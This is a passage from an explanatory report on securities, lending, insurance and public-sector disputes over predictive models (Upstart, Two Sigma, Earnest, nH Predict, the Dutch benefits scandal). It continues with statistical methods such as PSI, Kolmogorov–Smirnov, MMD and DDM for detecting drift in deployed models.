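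Zillow then fought the decision to let shareholders sue as a class, but the Ninth Circuit (2025) upheld it. In a brief to the Supreme Court, Zillow (2026) argued that the lower courts should have asked whether its later announcements corrected its earlier statements. This objection has some force, because an admission that prices are hard to forecast does not obviously correct a statement about strong demand. But the Supreme Court declined to hear the appeal on 5 October 2026 (US Supreme Court docket, *Zillow Group, Inc., et al., Petitioners v. Jeremy Jaeger*, 2026).

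Just over three weeks later, Zillow agreed to pay $212.5 million, of which insurance would cover about $48 million, according to *Zillow to pay $212.5 million to settle class action* (Stempel, 2026). Zillow did not admit wrongdoing, and the settlement requires a judge's approval. The shareholders' lawyers, Hagens Berman (2026), believe it is the largest securities settlement in that federal district's history.

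### Upstart

Upstart's models estimate how risky loan applicants are, and the company earns most of its revenue from fees paid by the banks that use its platform. Investors have sued it twice, with nearly opposite complaints about how its models respond to the economy.

In 2022, investors alleged that Upstart's lending model could not adequately account for factors such as interest rates, and that fewer applicants got loans as a result. Interest rates had risen and pandemic stimulus payments had ended. In September 2023, Judge Algenon Marbley allowed some of the claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Loses Bid to Escape Investors' AI Suit* (2023). He certified a class in March 2025, and the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse listed the case as ongoing that June. The investors filed an amended complaint in September 2025.

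The second suit concerns Model 22, which Upstart launched in May 2025. Rosen Law Firm's *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Federal Securities Laws* quotes executives on the model. On 5 August Dave Girouard, the chief executive, said it was the main reason the *conversion rate*, the share of applications that become loans, had risen from 19 to 24 per cent. Upstart also raised its 2025 revenue forecast from $1.01 billion to $1.055 billion.

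On 4 November Upstart cut the forecast to $1.035 billion. The conversion rate had dropped to 20.6 per cent because worrying economic signals had made the model more conservative. Girouard said the model was "maybe overreacting", but argued that this was better than reacting too little. The shares fell 9.71 per cent the next day.

The investor Anthony Dunn sued Upstart on 7 April 2026, alleging that Model 22 frequently overreacted and that executives had hidden this (Bloomberg Law's *Lending Platform Upstart Sued Again Over AI Performance on Risks* (2026)). The case went to Judge James Donato in California, and investors had until 8 June to apply to lead it, according to Kessler Topaz's *Upstart Holdings, Inc.* (2026). The suit surprised the securities litigation blogger at The D&O Diary (2026), who would have expected a lender's model to cause trouble by approving too many risky borrowers.

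### Drift or deliberate calibration?

Upstart's executives seem to have given conflicting accounts of the episode. Girouard said the system was "behaving exactly as it was designed". Paul Gu, then chief technology officer, said the company was "knowingly making a choice" to be more conservative early in the quarter, but he also blamed measurement error.

These accounts are compatible if the model was designed to react quickly. Suppose it monitors 10,000 loan payments a month, and borrowers normally miss 2 per cent of them. By chance alone, the observed rate will typically be off by about √(0.02 × 0.98 / 10,000), or 0.14 percentage points. If the observed rate is 2.14 per cent and the model uses it without adjustment, it will raise everyone's estimated risk by 7 per cent and refuse some applicants near the cut-off, although the underlying rate hasn't changed. Averaging over four months would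 halve the error, but the model would then take longer to respond to a real recession.

How fast a model reacts is therefore a design decision. Gu said Upstart had invested heavily over several years in making its models the fastest, which may have been partly a response to the problems that led to the first lawsuit. Gu also said the company had since cut the measurement error by about half.

On this evidence, the episode was mostly a calibration problem. Upstart's own index of economic risk rose modestly in July and August 2025 and then fell back, and Girouard saw no material decline in borrowers' credit strength. There may have been a little concept drift, but the model seems to have responded too strongly to it. It is less clear what Gu meant by a "choice". He may have been describing the model's general design, or staff may have deliberately tightened lending that summer. Deliberate tightening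 would be worse for Upstart, because staff might have decided on it before the optimistic statements of 5 August.

Upstart can also argue that its accuracy figures could be true even if Dunn is right about the model's overreaction. In August Gu said Model 22 had a "separation accuracy" advantage of 171.2 per cent over a textbook credit model. Separation appears to mean telling safer borrowers from riskier ones, which is close to discrimination in the statistical sense. The overreaction raised the estimated risk of borrowers in general, which is a problem of calibration. A model can rank borrowers very well while overestimating the risk of all of them. Dunn can reply that Upstart also credited the model with higher approvals and revenue, and that these were what investors cared about.

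### Records that would help each side

Each dispute turns on facts that the company's internal records could largely settle.

| Company | Useful record | Helps investors if | Helps the company if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opendoor | Algorithm's offers compared with resale prices, month by month | Errors were already large when executives praised the algorithm | Errors stayed small until the market turned |
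| Zillow | Algorithm's price, overlay and resale price for each home | Homes resold for about the algorithm's price, so the overlay explains the loss | Homes resold for far less than the algorithm's price |
| Upstart | Daily conversion rates and changes to the model's settings in July and August 2025 | Executives knew before 5 August that the model was cutting approvals | Approvals fell only later, or the early fall looked like noise |

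Investors would have to interpret Zillow's resale prices carefully, because cheaper renovations and the rush to sell about 7,000 homes could also have lowered them. To support a fraud claim, they would also need emails, dashboards or meeting notes showing which executives saw the figures, and when.

Investors must make detailed allegations before they can demand a company's internal documents, so they depend heavily on former employees. The eight who gave accounts in the Opendoor case could describe how analysts worked, but the plaintiffs had no test result to cite.

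Close monitoring can also create evidence against a company. If Upstart's engineers had reported in July that the model was overreacting, their report would help Dunn prove that executives knew. Still, not checking would give a company little protection under Section 11, where investors don't have to prove knowledge, and would leave it without its best defence, a dated test showing that the model was accurate when executives said it was.

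## Penalties and lawsuits over criteria used without proper approval

An organisation can face penalties for the criteria its system applied even if it made no false statements to investors. These cases depend on whether someone with the authority to approve a criterion did so, and whether the law allowed that criterion. The facts are better established in some cases than in others, because a regulator may have made findings, a prosecutor or plaintiff may have made allegations that no court has tested, or a company may have paid to settle without admitting anything.

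### Two Sigma's altered trading models

Two Sigma, a New York investment firm, uses forecasts from computer models to trade clients' money. Employees called modellers build the models, and the firm approves each one before using it. Each model has *parameters*, numerical settings that shape its forecasts, and anyone who can edit them can change how the model behaves after the firm has approved it.

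The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, alleges that Two Sigma employee Jian Wu changed 14 live models without proper approval between November 2021 and August 2023. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu told the company that the models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models.

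A copied forecast adds little for a firm that combines many models. Suppose two independent models' forecasts of a share's return are each off by about 4 percentage points, in either direction. Their average will typically be off by about 4/√2, or 2.8 points, because the errors partly cancel. If the second model copies the first, the average is off by the full 4 points. A firm that thinks the models are independent may also take their agreement as confirmation and buy more of the share than it should. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes caused Two Sigma to trade in amounts, concentrations and frequencies that differed from its intended strategies.

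Two Sigma used change tickets to log alterations to live software. A ticket records what its author chooses to report, so for the process to count as a review, a second person would have to compare the new values with the approved ones, rerun the model's tests and be able to reject the change. Without that check, a model could keep its approved status while running on parameters that only Wu had chosen.

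The altered models made more than $400 million for some accounts and cost others about $165 million, which Two Sigma repaid. The net gain across all accounts was roughly $235 million or more, so the firm's total profit would not have revealed the problem. The clients who lost money were still entitled to the strategy they had signed up for.

In January 2025 Two Sigma agreed to pay a $90 million penalty without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC found that employees had recognised weaknesses in the models by March 2019, that the firm did not deal with them until August 2023, and that it had failed to supervise the modeller. The penalty also covered exit agreements that broke a rule protecting whistleblowers.

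The claims against Wu himself remain allegations. In September 2025 the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York charged him with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering (*Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*). Prosecutors allege that the changes and misrepresentations earned him year-end pay of about $23 million, and that when the firm uncovered the scheme he altered the parameters again to hide what he had done. Two Sigma fired him in 2024. He was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. The SEC filed a civil suit the same day, seeking the return of his gains, a penalty and a ban from working with investment advisers.

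Prosecutors also allege that Wu secretly tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform. If so, the firm's approval was unsound from the start. Restoring the approved parameters would have undone the later tampering, but the test results could not have served as a baseline.

### Earnest's lending criteria

In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle allegations about how it had decided who got loans and at what price. The state Attorney General's Office investigated the company under Massachusetts consumer protection law and set out its allegations in the settlement document, an *Assurance of Discontinuance*. The document also relies on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a federal law against discrimination in lending. Earnest denies the allegations, and because it settled, no court decided whether they were true.

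Earnest had deliberately chosen some of the criteria. Its model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, in which people selected the inputs and weights they expected to predict default. Until 13 September 2017, one input was the *cohort default rate*, a federal figure for how often borrowers from a college default. An applicant from a college with a high default rate could get a lower score, and so be refused or charged a higher interest rate.

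A college's average default rate may help to predict default, but it is weak evidence about any one borrower. If 12 per cent of a college's borrowers default, the scorecard also lowers the scores of the 88 per cent who do not. The Attorney General alleges that the input was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White ones, and that Earnest broke the Equal Credit Opportunity Act each time it used the input. The settlement document gives no figures for this disparity.

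Earnest also chose its *knockout rules*, which reject applicants automatically. Until 30 June 2023, one of them rejected anyone who had neither US citizenship nor a green card, the American permit for permanent residence. Earnest applied this rule before people had submitted a full application, and so before anyone had looked at whether they could repay. The Attorney General alleges that this created a risk of discrimination by national origin. A lender might defend such a rule on the ground that it is harder to collect a debt from someone who may have to leave the country.

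Other criteria came from individual *underwriters*, the employees who assess loan applications. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or the credit committee to approve any exception to the model's recommendation. In practice, until 2018, underwriters could overrule the model on both approval and price, and Earnest had no procedure for recording when or why they did so. For example, an underwriter could offer better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, even if the model's score indicated a higher rate.

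Earnest gave underwriters a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to balance them, so they did it in different ways. Some applicants with similar finances got different results. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying adjustments, any one of which could move an application across the approval threshold.

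These personal judgements may then have influenced a later model. The Attorney General alleges that Earnest designed its model for new student loans, at least in part, to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. A model trained this way can learn to favour certain employers because underwriters did, even if nobody lists the employer's prestige as a criterion or checks whether it predicts repayment.

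The table separates what Earnest had decided from what, on the Attorney General's account, it had not examined.

| Criterion | What Earnest had decided | What it had not examined |
|---|---|---|
| College's default rate | To include it in the score with a set weight | Whether it affected racial groups differently |
| Immigration status | To refuse anyone without at least a green card | Whether the rule had unequal effects by national origin |
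| Career, degree and employer | To have underwriters consider them | How much each should count, and each exception |
| Patterns in past decisions | To have a new model replicate them | Which personal judgements the new model would absorb |

Even the deliberate choices lacked the approval that Earnest's own policy required. The compliance officer was supposed to receive written certification that any new criterion met the company's fair-lending policy. According to the Attorney General, no employee ever provided one.

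Earnest's rejection letters made the criteria harder to discover. American law requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing an application. Earnest's staff chose up to three reasons from a drop-down menu, but some versions of the menu left out educational factors that the models used. If the true reason was missing, staff chose another. Someone whose college had lowered their score might therefore be told that their income was too low, and try to raise it.

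Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons it gave refused applicants. When that model produced no reason, an employee had to work out why the lending model had refused the applicant, without being able to see how it had reached its result. The Attorney General alleges that sending inaccurate notices was a separate violation from using the criteria. A lender could therefore be liable for misreporting its criteria even if they were all lawful.

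Under the settlement, Earnest may not use the college default rate or a school's rank in any model, and must end the immigration rule. It must test its models and knockout rules for unfair effects every year, and plan for extra tests after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from staff. It must also record underwriters' overrides.

### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

At Earnest, people used more power than the written policy gave them. The accusation against UnitedHealth, an American health insurer, is that a tool took over a decision the company had reserved for people. Its subsidiary naviHealth built the tool, nH Predict, which compares a patient with records of about six million others and predicts how many days of care the patient will need after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth has used it for members of Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public insurance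 programme for older and disabled Americans.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin who broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year more, until he died. The two sides dispute whether an algorithm or a doctor made the decision to stop, though Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, writes that an algorithm "determined he was done".

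The plaintiffs sued in November 2023 and hope to represent other members whose care UnitedHealth cut off. Judge John Tunheim dismissed several of their claims because federal law overrides them, but let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. UnitedHealth had stated in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make claim decisions. If nH Predict made them instead, UnitedHealth may have broken that promise, so the plaintiffs don't have to prove that the tool's predictions were inaccurate.

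UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and calls that claim the suit's "faulty premise". In September 2026, UnitedHealth Group again denied all liability in its *Second Amended Answer to Amended Complaint*.

The plaintiffs allege that patients who appealed won about 90 per cent of the time, their best-known figure, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. These figures do little to establish how often the refusals were wrong. Out of 100,000 refusals, there would be 200 appeals and 180 reversals, and nobody would have reviewed the other 99,800 refusals. If each reversal means that the refusal was wrong, anywhere from 180 to 99,980 of the refusals could have been wrong. People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so social media posts that give the tool a 90 per cent error rate are probably wrong to treat the appeals as a random sample.

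High reversal rates aren't unique to nH Predict. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, also cites 2023 figures for all private Medicare plans. Patients appealed about 12 per cent of 3.2 million refusals of advance approval, and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. These figures suggest that insurers refuse a lot of care they should cover, but not that an algorithm is the reason.

naviHealth's targets for staff indicate that the tool's predictions were more than background information. According to Potter, the company's internal documents set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the predicted days, and staff who missed it risked discipline. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 per cent is less than five hours. If the target applied to each patient, it left almost no room for a doctor's judgement. If it applied to an employee's average, a longer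 stay for one patient would have to be offset by shorter stays for others.

An October 2024 US Senate subcommittee report found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. UnitedHealth adopted both at the same time, in 2019, so the increase could have come from nH Predict, from naviHealth's staff and incentives, or from a general decision to spend less. Separating these explanations requires internal records, and the parties spent much of 2026 arguing over which ones UnitedHealth had to hand over.

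Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins decided most of that argument on 9 March, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). UnitedHealth had to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers were trying to achieve, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors' decisions. It also had to hand over:

- policies for care in nursing facilities since January 2017, more than two years before it introduced the tool;
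- projections of how much it would save on care after hospital, including those linked to its purchase of naviHealth;
- performance, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended how long care should last;
- records of its internal AI Review Board's oversight of the tool.

The board's records could show what UnitedHealth had approved. If the board accepted nH Predict as guidance and managers then punished staff for departing from it, the company used the tool in a way the board had not approved. If the board knew about the targets, the tool's influence was closer to a deliberate policy, and would instead conflict with what UnitedHealth had told its members.

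Elkins refused the plaintiffs' request for the tool's data, rules and source code because she did not consider them relevant to a claim about broken contract terms. This makes sense if the only question is who decided, since the code would show how nH Predict arrived at 19 days but not whether a doctor felt free to allow 30. The order left open whether the tool made coverage decisions, which the court will consider later.

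Even complete records would need careful interpretation. If coverage usually ended on the predicted day, doctors might have been following the tool, or the tool might have accurately predicted what they would have decided anyway. Cases where a patient's notes clearly supported a longer stay than the forecast would be more informative. If reviewers still ended care on the predicted day in those cases, it would be hard to argue that the forecast was only advice.

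At a hearing on 1 September, Elkins allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026). UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Motion to Amend* (2026) identifies the defence as the federal filed rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages that would in effect change a price filed with a federal regulator. If the defence succeeds, UnitedHealth could win without any ruling on what nH Predict did.

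A trial is at least a year away. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued in May, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and required the case to be ready for trial by about 6 December 2027. At the September hearing, Elkins gave the plaintiffs another month to submit expert evidence and told both sides to propose new dates for the remaining steps, so these dates may move later.

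Humana also used nH Predict and faces a similar class action. Plaintiffs suing Cigna allege that a different system, PxDx, let the company's doctors refuse claims in batches, at about one a second. If so, a doctor formally made each decision but had no time to consider it, so a promise that physicians decide could be literally true and still mislead patients.

### Nationality in the Dutch childcare benefits system

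A Dutch regulator formally found that the country's tax authority had used an unlawful criterion in a risk model that selected childcare benefit applications for closer checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials had included it deliberately, but they had no legal basis for using it to assess risk.

The authority had a legitimate reason to hold some of this information, because entitlement depends partly on whether a person lives in the country lawfully. But that reason did not permit it to treat foreign nationality as a sign of possible fraud. Reviewers would have missed the problem if they had checked only whether the authority already held the data.

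Checking one group more often can also produce results that seem to justify the extra checks. Suppose 2 per cent of applications from both foreign nationals and Dutch citizens contain a serious error, but officials check 30 per cent of applications from foreign nationals and only 5 per cent from Dutch citizens. For every 1,000 applications from each group, they will find about six errors among the foreign nationals and one among the Dutch citizens. If they then use these results to update the model, foreign nationality will look like a strong predictor of error, although the groups are equally accurate.

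The newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws investigated the tax authority's treatment of parents, and members of parliament pressed the government for answers. The Dutch Data Protection Authority opened its own investigation in 2019. In July 2020 it concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. It objected to the use of nationality in the risk model and in searches for organised fraud, and to the storage of data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after the tax authority should have deleted it. In December 2021 the regulator imposed a fine of €2.75 million for breaches of data protection law.

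In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, and on 15 January 2021 Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned over the affair. The risk model was only part of the reason. The authority had wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded that families repay whole years of benefits over small mistakes, under a harsh reading of the law that the courts had long accepted. Removing nationality from the model would have made the selection fairer, but the parents it selected would still have faced the same demands.

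### J.S. Held's count of AI disputes

Lawsuits about how AI systems behave in use seem to be growing more common, though the evidence is limited. The consultancy J.S. Held (2026), which tracks AI disputes, announced in October that litigation was shifting from how systems are built to how they behave. Carolino (2026) reports in *AI cases are focusing more on how systems act after deployment* that the consultancy's dataset contains 468 disputes, 115 of which began between January and September 2026.

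Disputes over copyright and training data remain prominent in the total. They usually concern what a developer copied rather than how the finished model behaves, so the total is not a count of systems that went wrong. J.S. Held bases the claimed shift on the 42 disputes it added in the third quarter, about 9 per cent of the dataset. These include cases about products' outputs and safeguards, automated decisions, statements to investors and oversight by company boards.

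J.S. Held expects courts to ask which version of the system was running, which inputs, prompts and outside sources affected the result, and what the system produced or decided. It also expects them to ask what testing, monitoring and human review were in place, what the organisation knew or told others, what harm occurred, and how to put a value on that harm. Relevant evidence could include system logs, test results, records of human review and governance documents.

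J.S. Held sells technical and financial expertise to lawyers in AI disputes, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, which includes having experts in technology, finance and governance work from a single factual record. Still, several of the firm's questions match those regulators and judges have asked. The Two Sigma case depended on which parameters were live on which dates, and Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to produce evidence about human review and oversight.

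Estimating the harm may be harder than showing what the system did. Two Sigma could estimate its clients' losses because it had a record of every trade. Earnest's immigration rule turned people away before they submitted a full application, so nobody can now establish whether the company would otherwise have lent to them, or at what rate.

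## Detecting drift in predictive models

A bank that regularly compares its live system with the baseline can often discover drift before borrowers, regulators or investors do. It can monitor the model's inputs, its outputs or the outcomes the model is meant to predict.

Inputs are available immediately, so checking them can reveal a broken feed or a new type of applicant within a day. The check can't show whether the predictions have become worse. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a variable that treats more than two credit enquiries in two months as a sign of high risk. If a new lender checks everyone's credit file for a marketing campaign, everyone gains an enquiry. The inputs shift and applicants are scored as riskier, although nobody has become a riskier borrower.

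Outputs are available just as early, and they reflect how heavily the model weights each input. But opposite shifts in the inputs can cancel out. If applicants' incomes fall while their repayment histories improve, the average predicted risk may stay the same although the bank is now lending to different people.

Only outcomes show whether the predictions were right. In lending, outcomes may take 12 months to arrive, and the bank never sees them for applicants it refused. The bank therefore needs to monitor the model's inputs and outputs for early signs of drift, then use outcomes to check whether the predictions have become less accurate.

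### The population stability index

Lenders' usual check on inputs and scores is the *population stability index* (PSI). The bank sorts cases into groups, such as income bands, and compares each group's share of the baseline, p, with its share of the live data, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) ln(q / p)

Σ is the sum over all the groups, and ln is the natural logarithm. If a group shrinks, both factors in its term are negative, so the term is positive and cannot cancel the term of a group that grows.

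| Income band | Baseline share p | Live share q | q − p | ln(q / p) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |

The PSI is about 0.063. By the usual rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and above 0.25 means a substantial change, so the bank would not raise an alert.

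Now suppose the live shares match the baseline exactly, but a recession doubles the risk of default in every band. Each q equals its p, so every term is zero and so is the PSI. The PSI of the model's scores is also zero, because the same inputs produce the same scores. This check therefore cannot detect pure concept drift, however severe.

The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. With three groups, a fixed baseline and m live cases, chance alone pushes the PSI above about 6/m one time in 20. For 100 cases that limit is 0.06, so the 0.063 in the table would be barely distinguishable from noise. For 10,000 cases the limit is 0.0006, so 0.063 would be overwhelming evidence of a real change, even though it is still below the alert level.

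The PSI is infinite if a group is empty in one of the two datasets. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that one small group can also dominate the total and cause a false alarm. It proposes replacing the fixed thresholds with a statistical test that has a controlled error rate.

### Kolmogorov–Smirnov and maximum mean discrepancy

The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares cumulative shares, meaning the fraction of cases at or below each value. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two:

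D = max |F_baseline(x) − F_live(x)|

In the income example, the cumulative shares are 0.5, 0.8 and 1 in the baseline and 0.4, 0.7 and 1 in the live data, so D is 0.1. The test gives a *p-value*, the probability of a gap at least this large if nothing has changed. The test requires values with a natural order, so it can be used on incomes but not on application channels (branch, online, phone).

With enough data, the test rejects stability even when the change is trivial. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men among 100,000 customers moves from 50 to 50.5 per cent. The p-value is 0.15 per cent, so the test rejects stability, though few lenders would think the change matters. One alternative in the paper is the overlap between the two distributions, calculated by taking the smaller of the two shares in each group and adding them up. For the income bands this is 0.4 +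 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.9, which a manager can read as 90 per cent in common.

Checks on one input at a time can miss a change in how inputs combine. Suppose high earners used to have small debts and now have large ones, while low earners have paid theirs off. Incomes and debts, taken separately, may look the same as before. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases instead. It relies on a *kernel*, k, a function that is close to 1 for two similar cases and close to 0 for two very different ones. If x and x′ are random cases from the baseline and y and y′ are random live cases, then

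MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where E means the average. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each dataset but only 0.5 between them, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both come from the same distribution, the three averages agree apart from sampling noise, and MMD² is close to zero. To judge whether 0.2 is more than noise, the software pools all the cases, splits them at random many times and checks how often a random split gives a value as large. This is a *permutation test*. Like the PSI, MMD can't detect pure concept drift when the cases it compares contain only inputs.

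### Following errors case by case

A *sequential detector* updates after every case instead of comparing two batches. One widely used example, the Drift Detection Method (DDM), tracks a model's error rate. After i predictions with known outcomes, it calculates the error rate e and its standard error, s = √(e(1 − e)/i). It stores the values of e and s from when their sum was lowest as e_min and s_min. DDM issues a warning when e + s reaches e_min + 2s_min and signals drift when e + s reaches e_min + 3s_min.

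Suppose a fraud model has been wrong on 100 of its first 1,000 transactions, and this is the lowest point so far. Then e_min is 0.10 and s_min is 0.0095, which puts the warning line at 0.119 and the drift line at 0.128. Fraudsters then change their methods, and the model starts to get 20 per cent of transactions wrong. After 106 more transactions, the overall error rate is 11.0 per cent, and the standard error of 0.9 points takes the total to the warning line. DDM signals drift about 240 transactions after the change. The team can then retrain the model on the transactions since the warning and restart DDM.

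DDM averages over everything since its last restart, so a long quiet period makes it slower to detect drift. If the fraudsters had changed their methods after 10,000 transactions instead of 1,000, DDM would have needed about 640 cases to detect the change. Another detector, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent errors and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the older part.

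### When outcomes arrive late

Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* that a bank may learn of a fraud only when a customer disputes a charge. Such a delay postpones detection by the same amount for any detector that needs outcomes. Oda (2026) measured this in *What Changed?* with a detector for changes in the link between inputs and outcomes. The detector needed 1,300 cases to detect a change when outcomes were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 cases late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 cases late.

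A lender can detect drift sooner by tracking an event that occurs earlier than default, such as a missed payment in the first three months, as long as it compares loans of the same age. But early missed payments are only a proxy for default, and the relation between the two can also drift.

Another option is to estimate accuracy from the model's own scores. *Performance Estimation in Binary Classification Using Calibrated Confidence* (Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that requires calibrated scores, so that, for example, 80 per cent of the transactions scored 0.8 are fraudulent. The model then has an 80 per cent chance of being right when it flags a transaction scored 0.8, and a 90 per cent chance when it clears one scored 0.1. The estimated accuracy is the average of these chances. For two flagged transactions scored 0.9 and 0.8, and two cleared ones scored 0.1 and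 0.3, it is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.7)/4, or 82.5 per cent.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the model is no longer well calibrated. Kivimäki and colleagues tested the method on eight public datasets. On one, from an online tutoring system, the average estimate was within 0.01 percentage points of the true accuracy when new data resembled the training data. On data from a shifted population, the model's true accuracy fell from 94.2 to 58.6 per cent, but the estimate was still about 90 per cent, an error of 31.6 points. On the other seven shifted datasets, the estimate was off by at most 6.2 points.

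Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, correct the calibration when the mix of inputs changes. They train a classifier to tell old cases from new ones, and give more weight to old cases that look new. If there are equal numbers of old and new cases, an old case that the classifier gives a 75 per cent chance of being new gets a weight of 0.75/0.25, or 3. They recalibrate the scores on these weighted old cases, whose outcomes they know, and then estimate accuracy as before. In tests on more than 900 combinations of US census data and models, this gave better estimates than any other method they tried.

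The repair assumes that people with given inputs still have the same outcomes as before, and concept drift breaks that assumption. If every applicant's risk of default doubles while the applications look the same, the scores and weights stay the same, and so does the estimated accuracy. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that identifying accuracy without new outcomes is in general as hard as identifying the best possible model, so every method that attempts it depends on an assumption about what has changed.

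Broken data can violate the same assumption. Leest and colleagues studied a model that predicts which users of a music streaming service will cancel. They measured its performance by *F1 score*, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines *precision* (the share of positive predictions that are right) with *recall* (the share of real positives that the model finds). When they changed the mix of users, an estimate of this score based on reweighting was off by only 0.01. They then simulated a failed link between two database tables, which made half the users appear inactive in the data. Active users looked like people about to leave, so the estimate was off by 0.16, more than the 0.09 error from assuming that nothing had changed.

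Their remedy is to find such faults in the data pipeline's records, reproduce them on old data with known outcomes, and measure the damage. This works only for the parts of the pipeline that keep records. If an organisation can pay to obtain a few outcomes, for instance by having staff investigate some transactions, *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) proposes spending the budget where the performance estimate is most uncertain.

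### How many cases, and how many false alarms

Even with prompt outcomes, small changes take a lot of data to detect. Suppose a bank wants to notice a rise in defaults from 4 to 5 per cent between two periods. It has to choose a *significance level*, the chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and a *power*, the chance of detecting a rise of that size if it happens. For the common choices of 5 and 80 per cent, the number of loans needed in each period is

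n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.04 × 0.96 + 0.05 × 0.95) / (0.05 − 0.04)² ≈ 6,700

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the two choices. A bank that makes 500 loans a month would need more than 13 months of lending in each period, and would then have to wait for the outcomes. Detecting a doubling from 4 to 8 per cent would take only about 550 loans per period.

A bank can test so many inputs so often that false alarms become a problem. If it tests 200 inputs every day at the 5 per cent level and none of them has changed, it should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 false alarms a day. Staff who investigate ten false alarms a day will soon start to ignore them.

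The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests, which here gives 0.025 per cent for each input. The bank would then have a false alarm on at most 5 per cent of days, or about 18 days a year. But a test of a proportion at this stricter level needs about 2.6 times as many cases to keep the same power. The bank could instead act only when an input fails on two consecutive days. If the days are independent, this cuts false alarms from ten a day to one every two days, but it delays the response by a day. The bank could also test less often, though Rao and colleagues list how often to monitor as an open question.

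### Recent comparisons of detectors

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs, gradually shifting people's ages in some runs and changing nothing in others. The table includes *adversarial validation*, which raises an alarm if a classifier can distinguish live cases from baseline cases too often. The drift results appear to be for 200 cases a day.

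| Detector | False-alarm days in 30, at 50 cases a day | False-alarm days in 30, at 200 cases a day | Drift days detected, 5-year shift | Drift days detected, 20-year shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI (alert at 0.2) | 30.0 | 1.6 | 40% | 84% |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 30% | 90% |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0% | 46% |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0% | 0% |

Sampling noise explains much of the PSI's poor result on small batches. With ten equal groups and 50 cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of roughly 9/50, or 0.18, for each input, which is close to the alert level. At 200 cases, the average is about 0.045. MMD missed every shift, which Singh attributes to the default kernel settings. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test's false-alarm count looks too low, since testing even one unchanged input at the 5 per cent level should produce false alarms on an average of 1.5 days in 30.

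In a larger comparison, detectors' performance depended heavily on the type of change. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, inserted artificial changes into seven real datasets and ran 14 detectors on them. When they abruptly shuffled the order of the input columns, a detector that watched only inputs had an F1 score of 0.98. When they swapped one outcome label for another, the same detector scored 0. SEED did best on swapped labels, with a score of 0.37, compared with 0.16 for ADWIN and 0.09 for DDM. A detector called GMA caught nearly every change, but only 5 to 8 per cent of its alarms were genuine.

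These figures may not apply to a bank. The models in the test learned from every new case, so their errors could fade before a detector reacted, whereas a bank's model usually stays fixed between releases. Cerqueira and colleagues also assumed that outcomes arrive immediately.

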